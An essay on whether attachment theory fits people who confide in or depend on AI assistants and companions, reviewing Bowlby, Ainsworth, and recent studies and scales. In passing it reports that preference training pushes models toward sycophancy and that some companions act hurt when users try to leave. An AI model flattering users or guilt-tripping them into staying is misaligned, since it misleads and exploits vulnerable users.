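# Attachment theory as a model of how people come to trust and rely on AI systems

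## Attachment theory and the AI systems it is applied to

Attachment theory tries to explain why people, from infancy onwards, turn to particular people for protection and comfort, and what they do when those people are missing or unreliable. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed it from the 1950s, and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth did much of the observation that made it testable. Researchers have recently started applying it to people who confide in AI systems, come to depend on them, and sometimes grieve when a company changes or withdraws them. Whether the theory fits these people depends on details of it that the everyday meaning of "attachment" doesn't include.

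Bowlby started from his colleague James Robertson's observations of young children during and after separations from their parents. According to a review by Belsky and Cassidy (1994), these observations raised the questions of why losing his mother distresses a young child so much and why he remains so apprehensive about losing her again after they are reunited. The standard explanation was that an infant loves its mother because she feeds it. Bowlby (1969), in *Attachment and Loss*, rejected this. One of his examples is an infant baboon, hand-reared by a researcher, that always sucked its bottle when hungry but turned to a separate dummy whenever it was alarmed, and quickly relaxed. Ainsworth (1969), in *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment*, also treated dependency and attachment as overlapping but substantially different. The distinction applies to machines too, since a person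 may be unable to do their job without a piece of software and still have no wish to turn to it when frightened.

### The attachment system

Bowlby borrowed his central idea from control engineering. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below a target temperature and off when the room reaches it. Bowlby proposed that a child regulates distance from a caregiver in a similar way, and he called the target the set-goal. When the child is further away than the circumstances allow, the attachment system switches on, and the child cries, calls, follows or clings until the distance closes. The child can reach the same goal by different means. Bowlby mentions that a child with limbs damaged by thalidomide will still get to his mother, by rolling if he has to. Very young babies do not yet seek a goal in this way (a four-month-old smiles the same whether the mother is coming or going),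 but goal-seeking takes over from about eight months, and more clearly after the first birthday. Bowlby thought the attachment system evolved for protection, above all from predators.

He also listed what switches the system on. The child may be tired, in pain, ill, hungry or cold. The caregiver may be absent, leaving, or pushing the child away. In the surroundings, something alarming may happen or another person may rebuff the child. These conditions go well beyond danger. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, note that the list covers a distressed user who is tired and alone at three in the morning. Oddly, a child whose mother rebuffs his clinging often clings more, because the system exists to correct for a caregiver who seems unlikely to stay close. A child who can see that his mother is attentive and ready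 to respond will wander further off.

The more strongly the attachment system is activated, the closer the contact needed to switch it off. A badly frightened or sick two-year-old needs physical contact with his mother. A slightly uneasy one may only need to see or hear her, or a less important caregiver may be enough. Bowlby thought that older children and adults could also keep contact through photographs, letters and telephone calls, so long as the need was not too intense. His account therefore doesn't rule out an attachment figure that consists only of text on a screen for mild distress, but it gives some reason to doubt that one would be enough for severe distress.

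The definition of the set-goal has changed since 1969. Bowlby first described it as physical closeness, but by his second volume, in 1973, he had moved to the caregiver's availability, meaning whether the child can reach her and expects her to respond. Ainsworth, Blehar and colleagues (1978) write in *Patterns of Attachment* that a caregiver in the same room gives little security if the child expects her to ignore him. They repeat Bowlby's comparison with an army in the field, which can fear the enemy but can also fear that its base has been cut off or that the officer in charge there will not hold it. Bowlby suggested calling the first kind of fear alarm and the second anxiety. Most researchers now describe the set-goal as felt security, a revision that Khan and Blagrove trace to later work on how attachment behaviour is organised. This revision makes the theory far easier to apply to adults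 and to AI systems, because a person can feel secure through something that is neither nearby nor human. It also makes the set-goal harder to measure, since researchers can observe a toddler's distance from a caregiver directly but have to infer felt security from behaviour or ask people about it.

Bowlby treated exploration as a separate system that competes with attachment, since exploring takes children away from the caregiver. Novelty activates this system and familiarity deactivates it. Children stop exploring when their attachment behaviour is strong and resume when they feel secure. A caregiver serves as a safe haven by comforting a child who comes in distress. The caregiver is also a secure base if their availability gives the child the confidence to go off and explore. In attachment theory, an attachment figure is a specific person, not interchangeable with others, whom someone uses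 as both a safe haven and a secure base.

In the exploration-reassurance cycle, a child goes off, comes or checks back for reassurance, and goes off again. Bowlby's best illustration is a study by Anderson, who watched 35 children in a park for fifteen minutes each. The children were aged roughly fifteen months to two and a half years, and their mothers were sitting still. Twenty-four children stayed within about 200 feet, going out and coming back without any action by the mother. Eight went further, drawn by things like swings, and their mothers followed. Only three had to be fetched because they had strayed or stayed out of sight. The children moved away in short bursts with many halts and came back faster. Of 49 return trips by seven of the children, only two seemed related to what the mother was doing. The child apparently drives the cycle, and the mother needs only to stay put and be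 reachable.

An attachment persists even when the attachment system is idle, as it often is. Ainsworth and colleagues warn against judging the strength of a bond by how much attachment behaviour a child shows, because a child shows more of it when tired or hungry than when rested, even though his bond to his mother hasn't changed. After a long separation, a child may show none at all and then, on reunion, cling harder than he ever did before. For the same reason, the number of hours a person spends with a chatbot is a poor measure of whether they are attached to it.

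### The Strange Situation

Ainsworth wanted to watch the system switch on and off under controlled conditions, so she and her colleagues devised the Strange Situation, which became the field's standard test. Simply Psychology's *Mary Ainsworth* describes a procedure for infants between nine and eighteen months old, with eight episodes of about three minutes each. An observer shows mother and baby into an unfamiliar room with toys, then leaves them there. A stranger comes in, talks to the mother and approaches the baby. The mother slips out, leaving the baby with the stranger. She returns and the stranger goes. She then leaves the baby alone. The stranger comes back, and in the last episode the mother returns.

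Ainsworth (1971) explains in *Individual Differences in Strange-Situational Behaviour of One-Year-Olds* that the episodes are ordered so that the first ones encourage exploration and the later ones, each more stressful than the last, prompt attachment behaviour. Observers record how much the baby explores, cries and searches for the missing mother. When she is present, they also score how actively the baby seeks closeness and contact, how hard it tries to keep that contact, and whether it resists or avoids her. In an early study of 56 infants just under a year old, Ainsworth and Bell (1970) found in *Attachment, Exploration, and Separation* that, as the theory predicts, babies explored more when the mother was present and cried and searched more when she was gone.

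Most of the differences between babies show when the mother returns. Secure babies use her as a base for exploring. When she leaves, they look for her and are often upset, and when she returns, they seek her out, settle and go back to the toys. Ainsworth (1979) describes two other groups, avoidant and resistant (sometimes called ambivalent). Avoidant babies rarely cry when the mother leaves, and when she returns they ignore her or mix approaching with turning away. Resistant babies show some anxiety even before she leaves and are intensely distressed by the separation. When she returns, they both seek close contact and resist it.

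In Ainsworth's original American sample, about 70% of babies were secure, 20% avoidant and 10% resistant, according to *Cross-Cultural Patterns of Attachment* (1988). Those figures served as a norm for years, but the secure share now looks somewhat high. In *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023), Madigan and colleagues pooled 285 studies covering 20,720 parent-child pairs and found that 51.6% of children were secure, 14.7% avoidant, 10.2% resistant and 23.5% disorganised. Researchers added this fourth category later for babies whose behaviour at reunion shows no coherent strategy. Part of the fall in the secure share reflects the extra category, and part may reflect the wider range of families in later studies.

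Ainsworth counted avoidant babies as attached, though insecurely, even if they did not cry when their mother left and seemed not to care about her. Calm at separation is therefore weak evidence that a baby is not attached, and loud protest doesn't do much to show that an attachment is strong.

### Which bonds count as attachments

People have many close ties that are not attachments. In a 1989 article Ainsworth, in *Attachments Beyond Infancy*, set out a wider class that she called affectional bonds, and then said what extra feature makes one of them an attachment. She wrote in running prose; Khan and Blagrove restate her definition as a numbered list, which in slightly plainer words runs:

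1. The bond lasts.
2. It is to a specific individual, whom nobody else can simply replace.
3. It matters emotionally.
4. The person wants to stay close to, or in contact with, that individual.
5. Separation against the person's will causes distress.
6. The person seeks security and comfort from that individual, and can move off from them with confidence to do other things.

The first five define an affectional bond, and only the sixth makes it an attachment. Ainsworth's clearest example of the difference is a mother's bond to her baby. It is strong and lasting, and she would grieve terribly at its loss, but she does not normally look to the baby for her own security. In this vocabulary, the baby is attached to her, while she is bonded to the baby. Friendships can be attachments or only bonds. Ainsworth agreed with an earlier suggestion that soldiers who have served together may be attached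 in this sense, since each feels safer with the other. A therapist can also be an attachment figure for a limited time, by giving patients a secure base from which to examine their own lives.

Two features of Ainsworth's definition of an affectional bond matter for AI. First, the bond belongs to one individual, whereas a relationship belongs to a pair. A person can therefore have a bond to someone who does not return it, and on her definition, whether a chatbot feels anything is irrelevant to whether its user is attached. Second, because many attachments are insecure, her sixth criterion requires only that the person seek a closeness that would make them feel secure if they found it. Khan and Blagrove call this criterion "security provision" and want evidence that an artificial partner does serve as a haven and base. Their version is a better test of whether a system benefits its user, but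 it looks too strict as a test of attachment, because a resistant baby, who gets little comfort from its mother and keeps trying, might fail it.

### Internal working models, and attachment in adults

A control system whose goal is the caregiver's availability needs a way to estimate it. Bowlby proposed that children do this with an internal working model, a set of learned expectations about how the caregiver will behave, how the child himself will behave, and how each affects the other. He thought children begin building these models towards the end of the first year and then use them to plan. Children with different models can interpret the same event differently. A baby whose mother has usually answered his signals expects her to come back, and a short absence does not contradict that expectation. Ainsworth and colleagues argue that a baby without this experience becomes anxious even during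 small everyday separations.

The model is based on how the caregiver has behaved, which Ainsworth built a scale from 1 to 9 to rate. A highly sensitive mother notices her baby's signals, reads them correctly, and responds appropriately and soon enough for the baby to connect the response with the signal. According to the scale's instructions, from about the second year the most appropriate response is often a compromise between what the child is asking for and what will make him feel most secure and competent in the long run. Bowlby reports that the pattern a child shows in the Strange Situation correlates strongly with how his mother treats him.

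Working models tend to persist, but they can change. In two middle-class American samples that Bowlby cites, 81% of 47 babies and 96% of 50 showed the same attachment pattern at eighteen months as at twelve. In a sample of 100 from poorer and less settled families, a third changed over the same six months, some for the better and some for the worse. The mothers of those who went from secure to anxious reported more stressful events. A child can also show one pattern with his mother and another with his father, so at this age the pattern describes a particular relationship more than it describes the child.

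In 1987, the American psychologists Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver extended attachment theory to adults in *Romantic Love Conceptualized as an Attachment Process*. They rewrote the three infant patterns as short paragraphs about how people feel in romantic relationships, printed them in a Denver newspaper, and asked readers which one described them best. Of 620 replies, 56% chose the secure paragraph, 25% the avoidant and 19% the anxious one. These proportions roughly resembled those found in infants, which attracted a lot of attention. The resemblance is suggestive at most, because newspaper readers who answer a love quiz are not a random sample, and choosing a paragraph about oneself is a very different test from being filmed as an infant with one's mother.

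Later researchers stopped sorting people into three categories. In 1998 Kelly Brennan, Catherine Clark and Shaver gave more than a thousand students the items from the many questionnaires then in use, and found that the answers varied mainly along two dimensions. Attachment anxiety is a tendency to fear abandonment and seek reassurance intensely, and attachment avoidance is a tendency to keep one's distance and avoid depending on others. Each person gets a score on both, and a secure adult is someone who scores low on both. Nearly all studies relating attachment to the use of AI measure attachment with questionnaires of this kind. These record how people say they generally feel in close relationships, not what they do when a particular figure leaves the room, and a high score does not show that someone is attached to anything in particular.

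Attachment anxiety develops when an attachment figure responds only some of the time. Giving up is risky and calling louder sometimes works, so the person's attachment system becomes more active. This is called hyperactivation, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) suggests that AI products that change abruptly may induce it in their users.

### The AI systems

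The systems are conversational programs that run on large language models. A language model takes in text and produces more text that fits it. The company that runs the system, the provider, first trains the model on a very large body of writing and then trains it further towards the behaviour it wants. In part of this second stage, people compare alternative answers and say which they prefer, and the provider adjusts the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. This is a large part of why the systems are polite and patient and seem interested. It also pushes them towards sycophancy, the tendency to say what pleases the user instead of what is true or useful. A mother near the top of Ainsworth's scale would sometimes disappoint her child for the child's own sake, but training on people's preferences does not automatically push a model to do the same for a user.

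Users interact with a persona, a character with a name and a manner, which comes partly from training and partly from written instructions that the provider sends along with the user's messages. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, present a general-purpose helper. AI companions, such as Replika, present a friend or partner, and their providers build them for a continuing emotional relationship. De Freitas gives user numbers that range from 2.5 million for Replika to over 660 million for the Chinese system XiaoIce, and cites an American survey in which nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried a companion at least once. He distinguishes the two kinds partly by tone, describing companions as empathetic and assistants as neutral. That distinction has become less clear, because assistants can be very warm and people confide in them too. The two kinds still differ in purpose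 and in how users feel about them. In surveys he reports, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship on the list.

An AI system's memory differs from a person's because talking to a user does not ordinarily change the model. A new conversation starts with no trace of earlier ones. When a system appears to remember a user's divorce or the name of their dog, the software around the model has stored notes or passages from past conversations and added them to the text the model receives. The system's memory is only as complete as these records, and if someone deletes them, the model has no other information about the user, however long they have been talking to it.

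Providers also replace the model every so often, or rewrite the instructions that shape its persona. The name, app and stored notes may stay the same while what produces the words changes, and users sometimes notice at once. The same model can also serve millions of people at once under many different names. Ainsworth and colleagues assumed that a child can conceive of an attachment figure as persisting in time and space, even when out of sight. When the figure is a mother, it is clear what persists. For a Replika user, the figure could be the model, the persona, the file of notes or the company, and each of these can change without the others.

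## Attachment figure: whether an AI system can be one

An attachment figure has to serve as both a safe haven and a secure base, which is a demanding standard for software. Researchers have used the word "attachment" for relying on an AI system, enjoying it, missing it and struggling to stop using it, but people can do any of these without the system being an attachment figure.

### Ties that resemble attachment

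A translator who works with ChatGPT all day might be annoyed whenever it goes down, but open Gemini, finish the job and think no more about it. For her, ChatGPT is a tool she likes, and any tool that worked as well would do. Speaking of it affectionately wouldn't change this. As Khan and Blagrove point out, owners of robotic vacuum cleaners name them, give them genders and adapt their homes to them, so such language can't show on its own that a bond has formed. By contrast, some operators of bomb-disposal robots turn down an identical replacement and want their own damaged unit repaired, which suggests that they care about that particular machine.

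Time and place prompt a habit, such as always chatting with an AI system over breakfast, whereas fear, illness, tiredness or loneliness prompt attachment behaviour. Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, reports a study in which users often relied on chatbots for stability, but the bond rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection. Even the habit may be fairly weak. De Freitas describes a trial that assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games proved more habit-forming.

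Companionship is closer to attachment but still differs from it. A retired man might spend most evenings discussing football with Replika and enjoy its company, yet ring his sister when he is frightened about a biopsy result. His safe haven is then his sister rather than Replika. Companionship also has to be pleasant, at least by the definition Banks and Li drew from 71 works on machine companionship (quoted by Khan and Blagrove). Attachment doesn't have to be pleasant, since resistant babies are attached to mothers who bring them little comfort.

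Some people follow an AI persona the way others follow a singer. They read its posts, feel that they know it and would be sorry if it disappeared, but it has never answered them. Psychologists call such one-sided ties parasocial. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, distinguishes them from attachment, while De Freitas treats some of them as attachments. A bond doesn't have to be returned, so whether a fan is attached to a celebrity depends less on whether the celebrity ever answers than on whether the fan seeks security from them.

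Addiction is the hardest of these to tell apart from attachment, because attachment theory also predicts distress at losing access. A student might, for example, play out stories with a chatbot character until four in the morning, having twice deleted the app and reinstalled it. PsyPost reports an analysis of users like this, whose accounts matched established criteria for behavioural addiction. The chatbot dominated their thoughts, their attempts to quit failed, and they were distressed when they couldn't reach it.

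How a person behaves when access returns should help distinguish attachment from addiction. Reaching the figure meets the attachment system's goal, so a securely attached person settles and goes back to other things. Someone with an addiction carries on even as the use crowds out the rest of their life and harms them. The test is imperfect, since a baby with resistant attachment doesn't settle at reunion either, and an anxiously attached user might look much like an addicted one. Researchers often haven't tried to separate the two. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* found eight studies of emotional dependence on AI, five of which used an addiction framework to measure attachment-like behaviour.

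### The case that AI companions are attachment figures

De Freitas argues that people who use AI companions are attached to them in the full sense. He looks for four markers that psychologists commonly use. People try to stay close to an attachment figure, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and rely on it as a secure base for acting in the world. He finds some evidence of each. In an interview study, 14 Replika users talked to the app daily, and some kept it open while they worked or visited it before bed. Other users grieved on Reddit when the company removed its erotic roleplay feature. In experiments, talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness. Students who spent six weeks with a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students without one. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative, because the studies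 rarely compare the app with other sources of support.

De Freitas makes a reasonable case that companions produce behaviour like attachment, but he takes his evidence for the different markers mostly from different people using different products. An attachment requires all the markers to hold between one person and one figure. A bot can comfort someone in their first conversation, well before any bond has formed, and a student can feel better connected to a university for many reasons unrelated to having a secure base.

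De Freitas goes further and calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", meaning that they draw out unusually strong attachment behaviour. He compares five kinds of thing that people become attached to on seven features, which he thinks intensify attachment or the urge to give care:

- Objects are reliably available, and the comparison gives them little else.
- Celebrities seem to have an inner life, but they don't respond to the individual fan.
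- Pets respond, are available, have an inner life, don't judge and prompt their owners to look after them. They are weaker at seeming to understand what an owner feels, or at affirming it.
- Humans can understand and affirm as well, but they are less reliably available and they do judge.
- AI companions have all seven features. For inner life, it is enough that users perceive one.

The seventh feature, prompting people to give care, belongs to a separate argument about companions that act hurt when a user tries to leave.

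The comparison favours AI companions because it leaves out protection and physical contact, which are both central to Bowlby's account. Humans would score well on these features, dogs fairly well and chatbots hardly at all. Adding up features also doesn't show how strongly anyone is attached.

De Freitas has some direct evidence that users' attachments to AI companions are strong. Replika users told him and his colleagues that they expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, though less than that of a pet. This finding and users' high ratings of closeness support the claim that some users care far more about a companion than people do about other technology. They don't establish whether companions produce stronger attachments than people do. Surveys of active Replika users also leave out everyone who tried it,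 felt little and stopped.

### The case that nobody has shown it

Khan and Blagrove think that researchers have adopted the vocabulary of attachment without its standards of evidence. They propose four questions to ask about a particular person and a particular artificial agent:

1. Is there a tie to classify? It should have lasted beyond the first few weeks, when novelty explains much of the use. The person should seek contact voluntarily, say that the relationship matters, and show distress at a real interruption.
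2. Is it selective? The person should prefer this agent to another that is just as capable, with their shared history as the only difference.
3. What does the agent regulate? Its presence should measurably change the person's bodily state, for example by reducing the release of stress hormones.
4. Do the security functions operate? The person should seek out this agent when something activates the attachment system, or explore more when it is available.

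Question 3 comes from biology. In studies of animals such as prairie voles, a social bond means a lasting preference for one partner who helps regulate the animal's body. Khan and Blagrove call the human version an affective social bond and distinguish it from attachment, which is about security. The answers lead to one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | What a study must establish | Published examples |
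|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Yes to questions 1, 2 and 4 | None |
| Affective social bond | Yes to questions 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| Affiliative preference | Yes to questions 1 and 2 | Owners who paid a third party to keep their own AIBO robot dog running |
| Affectional tie | Yes to question 1 | Replika users after disruptive updates; operators of bomb-disposal robots |
| Non-specific regulation | A bodily effect, without evidence that it depends on this agent | Residents of a care home who shared two robotic seals |
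| No relationship to classify | Question 1 not satisfied | Seven studies, most of them brief |

An "affectional tie" is weaker than Ainsworth's affectional bond, which also requires that nobody else can replace the partner. A tie that doesn't meet that requirement would count here as an affiliative preference.

No human-machine pair in the published studies has met both requirements for an affective social bond, because there is no overlap between the studies with the best bodily measurements and those with the best evidence of a relationship. Several studies with "bonding" in the title or abstract contain no relationship to classify. In one of them, the evidence for a bond was a single questionnaire item, which 16 people answered after listening to two robot speeches of under three minutes each.

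The label "no relationship to classify" is misleading for some of these results. One robot spent more than five months in a classroom of toddlers, who came to treat it as a peer. It received this label because the researchers didn't assess separation distress or emotional significance. Khan and Blagrove themselves insist on separating "not tested" from "not met". Most of the studies they classify also concern physical robots, often over a single session. Their results are good evidence that the field uses its terms loosely, but they reveal little about someone who has confided in the same Replika every night for two years.

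The only chatbot results in Khan and Blagrove's comparison come from De Freitas and his colleagues, who studied what happened when companies changed or withdrew AI products. De Freitas now cites this research as evidence of attachment. Khan and Blagrove classify the bond as an affectional tie, because the researchers recorded distress at a real interruption but didn't offer users an equally good alternative or test whether the companion gave them security. Both sides accept the observations, including that the grief was real, but they disagree about how much a researcher must show before calling the bond attachment.

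In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied De Freitas's four markers to 12 other studies of robots and chatbots, two of them preprints, and reached a conclusion closer to Khan and Blagrove's. As Dolan reports, they accept that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but conclude that the studies don't establish either attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. One study surveyed students who used Replika. About 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. People would be expected to feel supported by an attachment figure, but they also feel supported by neighbours and helplines.

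The review is small and doesn't claim to be exhaustive. The records of the original search were lost, so each source had to be checked again. These limitations do little to weaken the review's conclusion, because it concludes only that the proof is missing.

### Whether attachment comes in degrees

In 2022, Rabb and colleagues proposed a spectrum from weak attachment to strong instead of a yes-or-no answer. They used the features that Bowlby and Ainsworth described to place every tie between a person and a robot on it. Mitchell and Jeon, who reviewed 30 studies of attachment in human-robot interaction, endorsed the spectrum because Ainsworth's strict definition would exclude the weaker ties that make up most of what researchers in the field study.

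Khan and Blagrove agree that weak ties deserve study but object that a single scale works only if the parts of a relationship rise and fall together. Research on humans and other animals suggests that security, bodily regulation and preference for a partner depend on separate mechanisms. The AIBO owners wanted their own unit, though nobody showed that it calmed them. Stress hormone levels improved in the care-home residents, but there was no evidence that they cared which seal they got. A single scale might put both groups at the same point, somewhere in the middle, and hide this difference.

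This objection to a single score seems right, but each part can still vary by degree, since one user may seek comfort from a companion far more readily than another. The objection also counts against De Freitas's word "hyper", which implies that attachment is one quantity that companions produce in unusually large amounts. His evidence would be easier to assess as separate claims about closeness, comfort and mourning.

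### What the questionnaires measure

Most attempts to measure attachment to AI rely on self-report. Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University developed the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) in 2025, through what Neuroscience News describes as two pilot studies and one formal study. The scale applies the two dimensions of adult attachment, anxiety and avoidance, to AI. Anxiety means wanting emotional reassurance from AI and fearing an inadequate response, and avoidance means discomfort with closeness to it. EHARS is useful for describing how people relate to AI, but a score presupposes a relationship worth describing. A person who finds the idea of intimacy with ChatGPT off-putting will score high on avoidance, but may simply have no interest in a relationship with it.

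Cheng and Yu (2026) built a 15-item AI Attachment Scale. They gave candidate items to 531 people and used factor analysis to find which answers tended to go together. They named the three resulting groups emotional support, separation distress and secure base, and checked this structure on another 375 people. People with more attachment anxiety scored higher on the scale (a coefficient of 0.44) and people with more avoidance scored lower (−0.53). The strongest predictor of scores was a tendency to see the AI as humanlike.

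The result for avoidance is hard to interpret. It may mean that avoidant people don't become attached to AI. But Ainsworth counted avoidant babies as attached despite their apparent indifference. If avoidant adults play down their ties to a chatbot in the same way, they will score low on a questionnaire even if they are attached.

Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed a second AI Attachment Scale, also with 15 items, in five studies with 1,259 participants. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* lists its factors as emotional closeness, social substitution (using AI in place of human contact) and normative regard (treating AI with respect or moral consideration). Khan and Blagrove note that the two scales have the same name but different factor structures. Someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort, sees friends as often as before and has no moral views about software might score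 high on Cheng and Yu's scale and fairly low on Kasturiratna and Hartanto's. Neither social substitution nor normative regard is among Ainsworth's criteria.

Robot research has the same problem. All 30 studies in Mitchell and Jeon's review used subjective measures. These included a romantic-love inventory, a customer-service rapport scale and a product-attitude scale. Sixteen of the studies lasted less than a day.

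Better questions would help, but no questionnaire alone could show that a security function operates. Safe haven and secure base are defined by how a person's behavior under stress and their exploration, respectively, differ depending on whether the figure is within reach. People filling in a questionnaire are usually neither under stress nor exploring. Researchers can't ask dogs whether their owners are a safe haven, so they test it by experiment. In one experiment, a stranger approached the dog in a threatening way, and the dog's heart rate changed less when its owner was there.

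People can also be mistaken about what a system does for them. Khan and Blagrove point out that someone may accurately report enjoying an agent without realising that their ordinary level of bodily arousal has come to depend on it. Conversely, a companion that remembers a user's history and speaks warmly may lead the user to describe a close relationship, whether or not they would go to it in a crisis. Many questionnaires also ask about AI in general, which Khan and Blagrove compare to asking people how they feel about cats to find out how they feel about their own cat.

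Self-report has some value as evidence. Research on attachment between adults relies on it heavily, and if the goal of the attachment system is felt security, asking people whether they feel secure is a sensible place to start. Khan and Blagrove accept self-report as evidence that a relationship matters to someone, but they object to using it as the only evidence for what the relationship does.

### God and pets

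Researchers have extended attachment theory to figures that aren't human. Granqvist, Mikulincer and Shaver argued in 2010 that believers' relationships with God "meet the definitional criteria for attachment relationships", even though God has no body. Believers pray when they are frightened or bereaved, and many say that faith gives them the confidence to face difficult things. If the argument is right, lacking a body or ordinary reciprocity doesn't disqualify an AI system from being an attachment figure.

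Khan and Blagrove cite this work for its method, which was to keep the criteria fixed and go through them one at a time instead of arguing from a general resemblance. Khan and Blagrove leave open whether the conclusion is true, which is prudent because their own procedure could hardly establish an attachment to God. No experimenter can make God temporarily unavailable or supply a matched alternative. If believers can nevertheless be attached to God, as seems plausible, then a tie can be an attachment even when no one can run the experiments that would establish it, so their procedure is best read as a standard for what researchers may claim.

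The comparison with God also has a limit. Most believers think God is powerful enough to protect them and wise enough to know how. A Replika user may feel understood by the app without thinking it could protect them from anything.

Pets are a more useful test case, because researchers can bring them into a laboratory or take them away. According to Khan and Blagrove, people often want to be near a pet as much as they want to be near a father or sibling, and in experiments pets serve as both a safe haven and a secure base. A dog's presence can also reduce a person's physiological response to stress. So an attachment figure doesn't need language or any understanding of its owner's problems. Chatbots have language but no body, and it is unclear how much the body matters. In one study, people spent month-long phases with a real dog and with AIBO, a robot dog, and the real dog was the better social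 companion.

### Which criteria AI use meets

Nothing in the theory excludes an AI system from being an attachment figure. The evidence varies by criterion and by user.

Some users of AI companions clearly meet several of Ainsworth's criteria for an affectional bond. They keep the relationship going for months, seek contact by choice, say that it matters, and are distressed when a company changes or withdraws the persona. ChatGPT users who rank it below all their human relationships probably don't meet the criterion of emotional significance, although an average ranking can hide a minority who feel otherwise. It is also hard to tell whether people using assistants are seeking closeness or just working.

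It is less certain whether the figure is irreplaceable. Some Replika users mourned a lost persona while the app still worked, which suggests that they wanted that particular chatbot. But the updated chatbot may also have been worse at what they liked, and no study has offered such users an equally good alternative. In at least one study on a related question, contact with a companion robot lowered the stress hormone cortisol in both owners and non-owners, so there was no sign that the effect depended on a relationship.

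The remaining criterion, seeking security from the figure, is what makes a bond an attachment. The evidence on it consists mostly of users' own accounts and studies that weren't designed to test it. The closest test is a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues, who placed robots in families' homes for seven days and then recorded what children did when their mothers left and came back. The children touched the robot more during the separation, as attachment theory predicts for a safe haven. The researchers didn't offer a second robot, so it is unclear whether the children wanted that robot in particular or reached for the nearest comforting thing.

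## Trust: expecting an AI system to be available and helpful

Most people who use an AI system are probably not attached to it, but they still have to decide how far to trust it. Attachment theory is relevant to this decision because a person's internal working model is largely a set of expectations about whether others will respond when needed. If the theory applies to AI users, their history with other people should affect how much they trust ChatGPT or Replika, and how they react when these systems don't help as expected.

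### Trust, reliance, dependence and felt security

Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work or help, whatever its motives. Trust adds the expectation of good will. The philosopher Annette Baier drew this distinction, and she counted infants among those who trust. Dependence is reliance that a person cannot easily give up without distress or loss of ability. Felt security is the feeling that one is safe or that help would come.

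On these definitions, trust and dependence both include reliance, so neither can occur without it. Otherwise the four come apart:

- A tourist uses Gemini to translate a menu. She relies on the translation, but she has no view about whether Gemini wishes her well, and she could just as easily ask the waiter.
- A tenant shows Claude his lease because he expects it to be on his side and point out anything unfair. He trusts it, but he doesn't depend on it, since his sister is a solicitor and would do the same. Reading the clauses doesn't make him feel any safer.
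- A programmer has used an AI assistant for so long that she struggles to write code without it. She depends on it, although she thinks the provider only wants her subscription and the whole arrangement makes her uneasy.
- A widower feels safer at night with Replika open beside his bed. He asks nothing of it and would ring a neighbour if he fell ill, so he has felt security without reliance.

Questionnaires often fail to separate these four. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, measured dependence in 666 Chinese adults with six indicators. Loss of control and distress clearly indicate dependence, but feeling understood, another of the six, doesn't necessarily, since someone can feel understood by a companion and still close the app without difficulty. Hours of use don't separate the four either. *Companionship-oriented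 conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment or with a central role in managing distress.

### How trust forms, according to attachment theory

In attachment theory, trust begins with a child's repeated calls for help. The child can learn from the caregiver's responses only if they depend on the child's signals, as a sensitive mother's do. Each response adjusts what the child expects of the next. When something frightening happens, a child who is confident of getting help goes to the caregiver, and a less confident child clings early or keeps away.

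Bowlby put no numbers on this process, but a simple calculation shows how old relationships could carry over into new ones. Suppose a new user treats past experience of other people as ten earlier calls for help, and estimates the chance of a helpful response as the share of all calls that have received one. A user who got help on nine of those calls starts at 90%, and one who got help on two starts at 20%. After twenty helpful replies from a chatbot, the first user is at 97% and the second at 73%. One bad reply then lowers these estimates to 94% and 71%. The user's history matters a great deal at first but less over time, and a single failure after many good responses lowers the estimate only slightly. The calculation leaves out a lot, including the tendency of anxiously attached people to call for help more when they are unsure of a response.

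Chatbots are well suited to this kind of learning because they reply within seconds, at any hour, to what the user has just written. But people mostly use them for ordinary work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, sorted 200 messages from young adults with high attachment anxiety or avoidance. Even among the anxious group, 59% of messages asked for technical or homework help, and only 13% were self-expression, such as writing about missing an ex. Learning that ChatGPT will fix her code does not teach a student that it will help when she panics. The first expectation might still lead to the second, since babies also form their expectations in ordinary moments, but those moments include being picked up while crying, which is not much like getting homework help.

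*The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* proposes a more radical version of the account, in which users may bond with an AI system before they deliberately judge its reliability, because conversation prompts people to react socially. The bond may then make them more willing to accept the system's recommendations. In traditional theories of trust, by contrast, trust is a condition of attachment.

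### How trust forms, according to automation research

Engineers became interested in trust because people who operated automated equipment sometimes relied on it too much and sometimes refused to use it. They took one of their main models from research on couples. In *Trust in Close Relationships* (1985), John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna divided trust into three parts. Predictability is the expectation that a partner will behave consistently. Dependability is a judgement about the partner's character, based especially on how they have behaved when something was at stake. Faith is confidence that the partner will keep caring in future situations that past evidence can't cover. Rempel and his colleagues expected these to develop in that order, because each requires a larger inference than the one before.

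Bonnie Muir applied this model to machines in 1987, and later tested it with Neville Moray in a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. In their 1996 study, operators trusted the automation mainly according to how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's output. Trust also developed in a different order from the one proposed for couples. Faith was the best predictor of trust early on, and dependability and predictability became important later. This makes sense because someone with a new machine, much like a first-time user of ChatGPT, has no record to go on and has to start from what the machine is supposed to do.

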